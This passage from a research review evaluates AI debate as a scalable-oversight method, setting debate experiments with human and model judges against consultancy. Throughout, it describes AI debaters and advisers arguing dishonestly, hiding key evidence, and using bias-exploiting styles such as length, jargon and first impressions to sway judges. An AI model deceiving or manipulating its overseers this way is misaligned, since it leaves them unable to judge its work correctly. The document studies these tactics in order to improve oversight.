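Michael and colleagues read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled what had gone wrong, often giving a session several labels. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had left out important evidence. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 25% the judge had ended the debate after one round, before anyone could answer a lie. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got a dishonest adviser to reveal the key evidence. The researchers infer that debate should improve as debaters get better, while consultancy should get worse as advisers get better at hiding things. The inference is reasonable, but the percentages come from only about two dozen failures of each kind. Dishonest debaters would also improve,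 and the researchers accept that those in the study may have missed winning strategies.

The same experiment also used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in place of the human debaters and advisers. Debate no longer helped the human judges, who were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 debated poorly, and about 35% of the text it quoted in debates had appeared earlier in the same debate, compared with 3% for people. It also lied poorly, which made consultancy look safer than it was. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer and only 74% when it defended a right one, perhaps because they could easily spot its clumsy lies but always had some doubt about an honest case.

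Accuracy in debate was 78% with GPT-4 and 84% with skilled human debaters. In consultancy, it was 80% with GPT-4 and 74% with skilled human advisers. Neither difference was statistically significant. Michael and colleagues see a trend that favours debate as models improve, but it needed a better test.

### Selecting for persuasion

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, provided that test. Their best debater was GPT-4-Turbo, which is now several generations old. They made it more persuasive without any further training, by a method called best-of-N selection. With N set to 16, each turn worked like this:

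1. The debater writes sixteen versions of its next argument.
2. A tool checks each quotation against the story.
3. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which hasn't seen the story, reads each version beside a stock reply in which the opponent merely insists that it is right.
4. The program records how much probability this copy gives to the debater's answer.
5. The version with the highest probability goes into the debate, and the program discards the other fifteen.

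The selection gives both debaters the same help and never uses the correct answer, so it could also be used in the hospital study, which has no answer key. The debates ran for three rounds under strict word limits, and consultants had twice as many words per turn as each debater. The table shows the results alongside those of the earlier experiment.

| Who argued and who judged | Direct judgment | Consultancy | Debate | With the full text |
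|---|---|---|---|---|
| People argued and judged (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimated ceiling) |
| GPT-4 argued, people judged (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% (estimated ceiling) |
| GPT-4-Turbo argued, people judged (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (readers in Pang and colleagues) |
| GPT-4-Turbo argued and judged (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

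The human judges were also better calibrated in debate, where they tended to be too cautious. They were at least 75% confident in their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

To test how persuasiveness affects a judge's accuracy, Khan and colleagues built twenty debaters from four models, using different amounts of selection and a second technique in which a model criticises a draft and the debater revises it. The researchers ran a tournament among the debaters and gave them chess-style ratings. Debaters won more often when they defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. When each debater argued against a copy of itself, the judge was more accurate with the highly rated debaters than with the weak ones. In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as the adviser got better at winning approval.

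This pattern is what one would hope for from a method meant to keep working as models become more capable, and it supports the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Khan and colleagues call it weak evidence for how debate would work between perfect players. The models' training towards honesty may again have weakened the dishonest side. The model that selected the arguments was also the judge. When a different model selected them, accuracy was lower and rose less clearly with the debater's rating, which suggests that part of the gain came from fitting arguments to one judge's preferences. This does not explain the whole gain, since accuracy also rose with persuasiveness under two other judges whose preferences played no role in the selection.

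The model judge's consultancy score deserves little weight. *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that this judge sided with the adviser about 90% of the time, whatever the adviser argued, which by itself keeps the score close to 50%. The 22-point gap between debate and consultancy therefore reflects the judge's tendency to agree more than the merits of debate. The model judge's rise from 48% under direct judgment to 76% under debate is better evidence, as is the human judges' ten-point gain over consultancy.

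### Did the judges weigh arguments or read quotations?

A judge who answers correctly after a debate about a story she cannot read may have compared two lines of reasoning, or one debater may have shown her the sentence that contains the answer. In the second case, the debate only helped her find information, so the result is little evidence of whether debate helps people judge a proposal whose flaw lies in its reasoning.

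Several findings suggest that debaters help the judge by finding relevant passages in the text. In the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, the passages raised accuracy but the arguments did not. In a similar test by Khan and colleagues, a model judge did worst when it saw arguments without quotations, better when it saw both, and best when it saw only quotations. Arguments in the debaters' own words gave the dishonest side room to explain away what the story said. In a survey taken before the main human trial, 13 of 16 judges said that they relied mostly on the quotations. The most common problem in the debates that human judges got wrong, present in 67% of them, was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations.

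The questions themselves may invite this. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for models that read long documents, reuses 202 of them and reports that most questions in the collection could be solved by extracting paragraphs from the text. Pang and colleagues designed the hard questions to defeat skimming, but a question can be hard to answer in 40 seconds because the right paragraph is hard to find, and still be easy once somebody has found it. However, readers thought that about a quarter of the hard questions required at least a third of the text.

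*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) defends hiding the text from the judge on the ground that it forces her to decide solely on the quality of the arguments. It is true that she has no source other than the debaters, but when they can show her verified quotations, she also sees parts of the text itself, and she can believe those without trusting anyone's reasoning.

The human debates give a better reason to doubt the pure retrieval explanation. Advisers in consultancy revealed 5.8% of the story on average and debaters only 3.5%, yet judges did better with the debaters, so seeing more text was evidently not the cause. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent has had the chance to refute it and failed.

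In the alien ship example, the honest writer says that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove this, because the claim covers all the text the judge hasn't seen. In consultancy, she can only take the adviser's word for it. In a debate, the other side could win at once by quoting a single mention, so its failure to do so is good evidence that there is none. The judge learns something about the whole story that no retrieved passage contains, but she does so by thinking about the debaters' incentives, not by following a difficult argument. The official could reason the same way if the defence claimed that no other hospital had incomplete records, provided the opponent had searched all eleven.

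Khan and colleagues accept that their results depend on verified quotations. Without these quotations, they write, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was correct, and the judge could not tell. They regard checkable evidence as part of any useful debate, and expect it to take other forms in other fields, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. They hid the text partly for a practical reason, since a judge who can solve the problem alone may ignore the debate, leaving the experimenter with nothing to measure.

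This is a good defence of using verified evidence in practice, and it would be reckless to hold a debate about the hospital study without such evidence. But the defence doesn't show that judges can evaluate reasoning they could not have produced, and the researchers don't claim that it does. They also point out that a model may know things that no tool can easily verify. Kenton and colleagues call the restriction to short verified quotations artificial and argue that experiments should also give debaters an advantage over judges in skills such as mathematics and logic. Later researchers have trained debaters on the same stories, which tests whether training helps but has the same limitation.

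### When the judge can read the passage

Judges are usually more accurate when they read the story than when they rely on a debate. GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it read the text, so the debates, at 76%, closed a little over 60% of the gap between judging without the story and judging with it. Kenton and colleagues also found, across three reading tasks, that debate beat direct judgment without the article but did not beat direct judgment with it.

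The gap looks smaller for people, who answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 89% for people who had the text. But the 89% comes from different readers and a broader set of hard questions. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly, so they expect people with the text to score above 89% on this narrower set.

Debate could still be useful for long documents, because reading the text is the better method only for someone who has the time and can understand it. Human debates took fewer than three rounds on average, and 3.5% of a 140-page study is about five pages. If a debate could reliably direct the official to the right five pages, it would save her most of the work even if she ignored the arguments.

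The official's situation is closest to that of Parrish and colleagues' judges, who could open the full text but had no time to read it. Passages chosen by opposing advocates helped those judges, but the accompanying arguments did not. The debates were short and the judges couldn't ask questions, so the official shouldn't conclude that arguments never help. She can test whether they help her. Before she reads either side's case, she can ask each debater for the lines of code and the tables it relies on, and write down what she thinks. If the arguments then change her mind, she should be able to name the line or table that changed it.

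Excerpts from the study will be harder to understand than excerpts from the stories. Anyone who reads English can understand a sentence about the ship's masters, but the official may not understand twelve lines of code that discard early deaths until someone explains them. She will need an explanation with each excerpt, and because no tool can verify an explanation the way it verifies a quotation, the other debater has to be able to challenge it.

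## Experiments in which a weaker model judges a visible task

The official can read every page of the hospital study, so if she misses the flaw, it will be because she couldn't follow the step that contains it. Visible-task experiments reproduce this situation, usually with a weaker model as the judge. The debaters' only advantage is that they are better at the task. An AI system that outperforms human experts would have the same kind of advantage over its human supervisors, so judging its proposals would resemble these experiments more than the story experiments, in which a well-chosen quotation could reveal the answer.

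Debate is harder when the judge can see the whole task, because a debater can't win by showing her a sentence she hasn't seen and must instead explain a step she can't follow in a way she can. Direct judgment, without a debate, is also harder to beat, because a judge may be able to solve a maths problem she can see but can do little more than guess about a story she hasn't read.

### Nine tasks and four judges

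Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test, with 128 questions from each of nine collections. Three collections were hidden-text tasks, five were visible text tasks covering school arithmetic, formal logic, general exams, graduate-level science and common misconceptions, and the ninth paired exam questions with images. In one arithmetic question, someone reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the judge has to pick the program that correctly calculates how many hours 120 pages will take. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 served as the debaters and the single adviser. The four judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5, all of them now several generations old.

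With assigned sides, debate beat consultancy on all three types of task, though the adviser in that comparison was wrong half the time. Direct judgment was much harder to beat. On the five visible text tasks, the results depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with direct judgment |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | more accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
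| Gemini Pro 1.5 | less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues give little weight to the first and last rows because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was as able as the debaters, which left no difference in ability for debate to make up for. Of the other two judges, one gained slightly from debate and the other did not. Their reading is sensible, but a single p-value of 0.037 among four judges is weak evidence that debate helped at all. On the image questions, debate and direct judgment again did not differ significantly.

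One possible reason is that developers train models to answer questions but rarely to judge debates, so the models have more practice at direct judgment. Kenton and colleagues suggest fine-tuning judges on debates to test this. They also asked the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, and accuracy stayed the same or fell. They suspect that weaker judges relied on their own reasoning instead of the better reasoning they were shown.

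More persuasive debaters made little difference on visible tasks. Khan and colleagues found that more skilled debaters gained a larger advantage from defending the truth, but Kenton and colleagues saw this only on hidden-text tasks. They describe the effect of stronger debaters on judge accuracy across all their tasks as relatively small.

### When the speaker picks the answer

The health authority's agent picked its own conclusion, so the results with open sides are closer to the official's case. Kenton and colleagues drew these results from their existing debates with assigned sides, selecting the cases in which a speaker was defending the answer its model would have given unprompted. That answer was right on 84% of the visible text questions and 71% of the image questions.

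In open consultancy, the judges accepted the adviser's answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so training an agent on their approval would not correct its mistakes. In open debate, the judges rejected wrong answers far more often, but they also rejected more right ones.

This benefit does not show up in overall accuracy. On the visible tasks, the strongest judge was about as accurate in open debate as in open consultancy, and weaker judges were less accurate. As in the invented example of the thousand studies, right answers far outnumbered wrong ones, so on the text questions, losing one point of accuracy on the right answers offset a gain of about five points on the wrong ones.

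### A critic for programs and puzzles

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, summarises more recent experiments, reported in full in their *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026). The experiments use proposer-critic debate, with two copies of one model in the two roles and a weaker model judging whether the proposer's answer is right. The critic may agree with the proposer, and both are told that they win together if the answer is right and the critic endorses it. The main comparison is with open consultancy, because comparing debate with an adviser that has to lie could exaggerate its benefit.

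The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, which hidden tests could grade, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle gives a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

The team scored judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy because consultancy tends to make judges agree with whatever they hear. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that endorses all 100 has the same 70% accuracy as one that endorses 50 of the right answers and rejects 20 of the wrong ones, but only the second judge distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

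Macro-F1 separates the two. It starts with a score for how well the judge picks out right answers:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Here a hit is a right answer that the judge endorses, a false alarm is a wrong answer it endorses, and a miss is a right answer it rejects. The same formula also gives a score for picking out wrong answers, where a hit is a wrong answer that the judge rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The judge that endorses everything gets 0.82 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, an average of 0.41. The other judge gets 0.77 and 0.57, an average of 0.67.

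Debate raised macro-F1 substantially on three pairings of debater and judge, and made no detectable difference on the other two.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Change in macro-F1, debate against consultancy | Wrong answers endorsed, as a share of all verdicts (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% |
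| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 points | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 points | 13.5% → 13.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points | 13.3% → 14.9% |

The two null results do not rule out a gain of up to about three to five points. The Gemini pairing is the most encouraging for the official, because its judge could solve only one puzzle in eight by itself but became much better at judging answers to the same puzzles with a critic's help.

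Endorsing a wrong answer is a false positive, and debate helped mainly by reducing these. The percentages in the last column look small because most answers were right. In the first pairing, about 26% of the programs were wrong, so by a rough calculation the judge endorsed about three in five of the wrong programs in consultancy and one in three in debate. The judges rejected right answers about as often in debate as in consultancy. Elasky and colleagues care most about false positives because rewarding a model for wrong answers teaches it that bad work is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

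In one programming problem, a critic helped the judge catch an error it had missed. The task was to build a tree, a branching structure of linked points, in which the sizes of all the branches add up to a requested total. A tree with *n* points can't have a total below 2*n* − 1, but the proposer's program only refused requests below *n*. Without a critic, the judge ticked off the problem's printed examples in a table and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a failing case. With three points, the program would accept a request for 3, although the minimum is 5. The judge then only had to check this one small sum, which it had not thought of itself, and it rejected the program.

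### Two conditions for a gain

Models are often better at checking answers than at producing them, but this advantage isn't enough to make a critic useful. All five debater models had it, and two of them still didn't help their judges. Two other conditions separated the models that helped from those that didn't.

**The critic must classify answers better than the judge does alone.** The team compared the macro-F1 of the critic's agree-or-disagree verdicts with that of a judge who saw only the problem and the answer. The critic scored higher in the three successful pairings. In the smaller Qwen pairing it led by only 0.7 points, and in the gpt-oss pairing it scored slightly lower, so those judges had little to learn from their critics.

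**The judge must check the criticism.** A judge can trace a program on the input the critic names, or it can weigh the critic's opinion against the proposer's without checking either. The team had another model, Claude Opus, read transcripts that ended in a correct verdict and record whether the judge had done its own checking. In the successful pairings, judges checked in at least 91% of the debates reviewed. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. Adding a critic seems to have given these two judges another opinion to rely on and less reason to check for themselves.

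In one of the gpt-oss debates, the program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the right answer was 1. The critic pointed to that input but misstated the program's output. The judge then made a table that wrongly listed a special rule for 0 in the program, and dismissed the criticism with 99% confidence.

Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show which one matters more or whether either would be enough alone. Elasky and colleagues stress that with only five pairings, their explanation is a hypothesis. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones, so general ability could explain some of the difference in results. The evidence on checking relies on the AI reviewer's labels, which no human has verified.

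The judge may also have contributed little in the successful pairings, where judges who had a critic scored within three points of the critic's own verdicts. The health authority could get nearly the same result by leaving the official out and recording whether the critic agrees with the study. Her checking becomes valuable if the critic might mislead her, deliberately or by accident. These experiments provide little evidence of how well a judge would cope with a critic that tried to mislead, because no critic was instructed to do so.

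Honest critics also made mistakes, mostly by failing to notice that an answer was wrong. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, in 85% to 100% of the failures that the AI reviewer examined, the critic had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem and checked the answer only within it. On the puzzles, judges likewise confirmed that the grid followed the proposer's rule without asking whether the rule fitted the examples. A critic could overlook the dropped hospital in the same way, so the official should tell it to start from the raw records and the original question.

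### Rebuttals, stronger judges and sceptical instructions

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the successful pairings, a judge that saw only the answer and that message reached the same verdict as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, and macro-F1 did not differ measurably. This shorter version also used about half as many tokens (the units in which models process text) on the programming problems. Adding a second adviser that argued for its own answer brought no detectable improvement in the larger Qwen pairing and made the smaller Qwen judge worse.

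Elasky and colleagues limit this finding to verdicts on finished answers, since rebuttals might still help to train debaters. The finding also comes from tasks where one failing input is decisive. The choices in the hospital study, by contrast, can have legitimate reasons that only the defence will bring up, so the official should allow at least one reply.

The size of the gain depended heavily on the judge and its instructions. The team repeated the judging step for the larger Qwen pairing with a stronger judge (the same 122B model that played the debaters) and a simpler prompt. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to construct its own check before deciding.

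| Judge and prompt | Consultancy (macro-F1) | Debate (macro-F1) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, sceptical | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| 35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| 122B, sceptical | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| 122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

Debate scored about the same in all four rows, while consultancy scored higher with a better judge or a better prompt. So half of debate's headline 14-point advantage over consultancy came from a prompt that made the judge less accurate when it heard only one side. The team treats 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. They did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so those gains may be inflated too.

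The sceptical prompt appears to have done harm by pushing the judge to find faults that did not exist. In one debate, the proposer and critic both correctly described how a program worked, but the judge rejected it, claiming that it would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line just above prevented that. The gpt-oss judge, however, did worse with the simpler prompt, partly because it more often failed to give its verdict in the required format. Telling a judge to be suspicious does not replace giving it a specific objection to check, and the best wording has to be found by testing it on the particular judge.

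### When both debaters are wrong

Three months earlier, two of the same researchers, Elasky and Nakasako, had reported nearly the opposite result. They tested weaker models on programming tasks and ARC-AGI puzzles, with GPT-5-nano judging GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-4B judging Qwen3-8B. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. Showing the judge the proposed answers without any speeches worked at least as well as debate in nearly every condition.

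The worst results came from a format in which two debaters each wrote and defended their own solution, and the judge could endorse both, one or neither. On the programming tasks with the GPT-5 models, the judge endorsed 30% of wrong solutions when it saw no speeches, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were right 62% of the time in consultancy and 11% in debate. Elasky and Nakasako think a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that at least one of them must be right.

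A debate between "12 percent" and "5 percent" could leave the official more confident that one of the figures was right when neither was. The later format avoids this problem because the judge sees a single answer and the critic has no rival solution to defend.

But the format can't be the whole explanation. The earlier experiments also included debates with one proposer and a critic, and the published counts imply that these did worse than consultancy in five of their eight conditions. The judges were weaker models, and the tasks were different too.

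*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers another explanation, that the programming tests were faulty. An automated review of the 1,140 tasks in the original collection flagged problems in 646 of them. One task asked for a series covering every day in a range, including both endpoints, so 1 to 10 January should give ten days, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters produced ten and the judge endorsed them, so the test marked all three as wrong. If debate helped the judge see that such programs met the instructions, that success would appear in the results as a rise in false positives.

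That could explain some of the 90%, but probably not the whole negative result. Debate significantly reduced accuracy in six of the eight two-proposer conditions. Only four of the eight used the programming tasks, so at least two of the losses were on puzzles, which a program grades by comparing grids cell by cell. The two accounts also conflict, because according to the earlier one, the researchers had already cleaned the programming tasks and the problem was gullible judges. Repeating the two-proposer debates on the repaired tasks would show how much the faulty tests mattered.

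### As the gap widens

All these judges were only moderately weaker than their debaters, whereas a person supervising a superhuman system could be much further behind. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what happens as the gap grows. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess on which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. They had models with different ratings debate and judge 20 questions from each of four collections, two of them hidden-text tasks. They then fitted lines relating a model's general rating to its skill in each role.

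On three of the four collections, better models made better judges, but better debaters were no more likely to mislead the judge. The second result makes sense if added ability helps the honest and dishonest sides equally. On the fourth collection, neither judging skill nor debating skill made much difference. Engels and colleagues consider the pattern promising, since a specialised judge might still judge well when debaters are very persuasive. However, better debaters did not make up for a weak judge, whereas Khan and colleagues had found that they could when judges hadn't read the story.

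The fitted lines imply that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7% of the time when the debaters are 400 points above the judge, and less often when they are stronger than that. A judge who flips a coin succeeds 50% of the time. Debate has a much higher success rate than the other three oversight games in the same paper, but random play almost never wins those games, so the comparison makes debate look better than it is.

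The 51.7% is a projection. The models in the study had ratings from 1103 to 1377, so no judge faced debaters even 300 points above it. The fitted lines are also uncertain because each collection had only 20 questions. The figure is a reason to doubt that debate will work across a large gap if it works across a small one, but it is too rough to use as a forecast for the official and her agent.

### A check to run beforehand

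The official can test for both conditions before she relies on a debate. Elasky and colleagues recommend using a small set of cases with known answers, similar to those the judge will face. The official first compares the critic's verdicts on these cases with the judge's unaided ones. She then holds short debates and reads the transcripts to see whether the judge checks the criticism. If either test fails, the researchers expect that more rounds of argument won't help.

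For the health authority, the check could go like this:

1. A statistician gathers past studies that specialists have examined closely, some sound and some flawed. If there are too few flawed ones, she makes more by planting errors, such as a line of code that drops inconvenient patients.
2. The official reads each study and records whether she thinks it is sound. The critic does the same separately.
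3. The statistician works out macro-F1 for both. If the critic doesn't do clearly better, its criticism is unlikely to improve the official's verdicts.
4. On a fresh set of studies, the official reads the critic's opening before she decides. The statistician notes whether she opens the code or tables it mentions, and what she finds there.

The fresh set should include some false objections. Critics in the programming experiments wrongly rejected a correct program in 3% to 11% of all cases, often because they traced the code incorrectly. If the official upholds a false objection without opening the code, she is relying on the critic's word, and she would have upheld a true objection the same way.

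Planted errors are probably easier to find than the ones a capable agent makes, so a good result sets an upper limit on what to expect. The set of studies also has to be fairly large. Even with 120 puzzles, the 14-point gain for the Gemini pairing had an uncertainty range of 6 to 23 points, and with 40 studies a difference of that size could easily be chance. The statistician should recheck any study where a debate contradicts the recorded answer, because the debates over programming tasks exposed many errors in the answer key.

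## How human judges decide, and what misleads them

The official will come to the debate about the hospital study with opinions. She may have campaigned for home visits for years, or watched two similar programmes fail, and either experience will make one side sound more sensible before it has offered any evidence. Judges in the story experiments had no such reason to favour a side when the question was where an alien ship was taking its captives. Three recent studies put people in a position more like hers. In two, many judges started with a false belief about the subject, and in the third, one debater used a persuasive style that had little to do with the evidence.

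### Judges who already have a view

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs to judge disputed factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. GPT-4o, now an old model, argued both sides in debate and was the single adviser in consultancy. Judges were 4 to 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, depending on the subject, and better calibrated.

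On the COVID-19 claims, debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and 4.7 points for sceptical judges. Sceptics may be harder to persuade, or the mainstream judges may have gained more from debate because the lone adviser in consultancy had misled them more. The mainstream judges tended to do worse than the sceptics in consultancy, but about as well in debate. The difference between the groups could also be due to chance (p = 0.13). It is safer to conclude that debate helped on average, and that sceptical judges who started out wrong also moved towards the truth.

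The advisers mostly argued by citing conflicting evidence. Two language models that reviewed the transcripts found this strategy for about two thirds of the claims in debate and about half of those in consultancy, and they rarely found emotional appeals. But nobody had trained these advisers to win, so they had no particular reason to look for the judges' weaknesses.

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of a human participant and asked it to judge as that person. These persona judges were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for the people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. They are also cheaper than human judges, but they reached the same verdict as the people only about two thirds of the time in debates, when coin flips would agree half the time, and the persona did not raise that agreement. Such a model may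 be useful to the health authority as an extra judge, but not as a way to learn what the official would have decided.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tests beliefs that people hold less firmly. Carro and her colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For each, they wrote a true and a false general belief, and pairs of specific statements, one fitting each belief. For example, someone who thinks that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will probably also think that American policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each, without knowing what the judge believed. Judges chose a statement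 before and after reading the debate.

The team collected 507 human judgments in five experiments. Two of the experiments continued with a group discussion, so the table gives those judges' accuracy beforehand.

| What the judge read | Right before | Right after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | not significant |
| A debate on the same statement | 41.3% | 57.6% | significant (p = 0.028) |
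| A debate on a related statement | 50.6% | 58.4% | not significant |
| A debate, before discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | not significant (p = 0.118) |
| A debate, before discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | not significant |

The main result is that judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. They were choosing between two statements, so they started below the 50% expected from guessing. The team had arranged for about half the judges in each experiment to hold the false general belief, which made the false statement look right to them. This design can show whether debate corrects mistaken judges more often than it misleads those who were right, and in this case it did. But the judges finished only 7.6 points above chance. The percentages imply about 92 judges, which gives a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the final figure alone would not rule out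 guessing.

These judges also started ten points behind those in consultancy. A group that scores unusually low by chance tends to score closer to average when asked again, which may explain part of the rise, but accuracy also rose in all the other debate groups. By a rough calculation, the four debate groups together went from 49% to 59%, and that ten-point gain is probably a better estimate of debate's effect here than sixteen points. The comparison with consultancy is less certain, since only about 80 people took part in it.

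The team also claims that the benefit carried over to related statements. If it did, a debate about the dropped hospital might make the official a better judge of the study's other exclusions. The team's evidence is that judges scored about the same whether or not the final question matched the debate. But the uncertainty on that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, and the rise in the related-statement group was not significant.

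Judges' confidence was more informative. Among people who judged a debate on the same statement, either alone or before a discussion, 61% were right. Among the roughly one quarter who rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right. An authority that acted only on these confident verdicts would avoid some mistakes but still be wrong one time in four. Judges who were less confident beforehand seemed to gain slightly more from debate, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Consultancy made judges more confident but no more accurate.

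Another reason for caution is that the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no specialist verified them. The statements were also difficult because the facts were unfamiliar, and a judge did not have to follow a chain of reasoning. The question of whether the study should have dropped a hospital differs because nobody can settle it by recalling or looking up a fact.

### People improved, but models knew more

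When the team gave the same debates to model judges, the results varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Three other large models did not change significantly. Three small open models got worse, and the smallest, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The study found that debate improved people's answers more reliably than it improved the models' answers. The paper's title could suggest that people are also better judges of these debates, but all five large models finished between 79% and 96%, far above the 57.6% for people. Most of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so a debate could add little.

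The researchers instructed model judges to start with either the true or the false general belief. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further toward its assigned belief, raising its accuracy from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and lowering it from 13% to 8% when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the false belief, improved from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret because the models were instructed to answer from the assigned perspective and also to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept its answer may have been following the first instruction, whereas a person with a false belief has no such instruction.

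### When the style changes the verdict

A debater can also win by presenting the same evidence more persuasively. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with debates about detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had most often blamed. In most of the debates, one side used a style meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgment: attachment to a first impression, a preference for longer answers, a tendency to miss faulty reasoning, or respect for technical language. The truthful side used the style in half of these debates, and the untruthful side used it in the other half. Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the suspect they thought was guilty, earning a small bonus if they were right.

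On average, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2. They helped both liars and truth-tellers.

The first speaker won 67% of verdicts when it used one of the styles and 50% when its opponent did, a difference of 17 points. The reported shift is half of that, because it is measured against a debate in which neither side uses the style.

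None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect on its own. The estimates ran from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and too few people saw each style to tell whether any one of them works or works better than another. Longer arguments had the largest estimate, but the debaters who wrote at length also got to make an extra supporting point, so some of that effect may have been a legitimate response to the extra point.

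The debates were also selected for their influence on judges. Before showing them to people, the researchers tested every debate that used a style on six model judges. They kept a debate only if the style moved at least one model towards the side using it and none away. Otherwise, they rewrote it. The 8.6 points are therefore an estimate for arguments already selected for influence, and ordinary writing in the same style would probably have less effect. But a debater that picks the best of sixteen drafts according to a model judge, as in the experiments of Khan and colleagues, selects its arguments in a similar way.

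A more serious limitation is that the opponent could not react to the style. When the researchers rewrote one side's speeches, they left the other side's unchanged. In a real debate, an opponent could tell the judge that half of a speech is padding or that a conclusion does not follow. Liu and colleagues write that style influenced verdicts even though the opposing side could respond, but its rebuttals answered a plainer version of the speech. The study shows that a judge is vulnerable when nobody points out the trick, but not how much a good opponent would help.

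The truthful side also had almost no advantage in these debates. Participants were right 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, or about 52% overall if the two groups were equal in size. Because participants did little better than chance, a change in style could easily sway them.

The first speaker won more often than the second, and Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between 63% and 41% to speaking order. But the study used only four stories, and the same side spoke first in every version of a story, so the first speaker may have had the better case in some of them. Carro and colleagues had earlier found that model judges favoured the second speaker, so the official cannot correct for order by always marking down the same speaking position.

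### Noticing the trick

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether either side had seemed biased. Only 30% of those who saw a styled debate correctly identified the side using the style. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for those who didn't. Because the question came after the verdict, people who had just voted against a debater may have been more willing to call it biased, so the difference doesn't show that warning people would protect them.

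Of the 242 people who explained their decision, those who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time. The others, who wrote about such things as a suspect's motive or opportunity, were right 46% of the time. This fits the story experiments, in which judges relied mostly on verified quotations. But it is also only a correlation, and the physical evidence may have happened to be decisive in the easier stories. Still, it is another reason for the official to look at each side's code and tables before its arguments.

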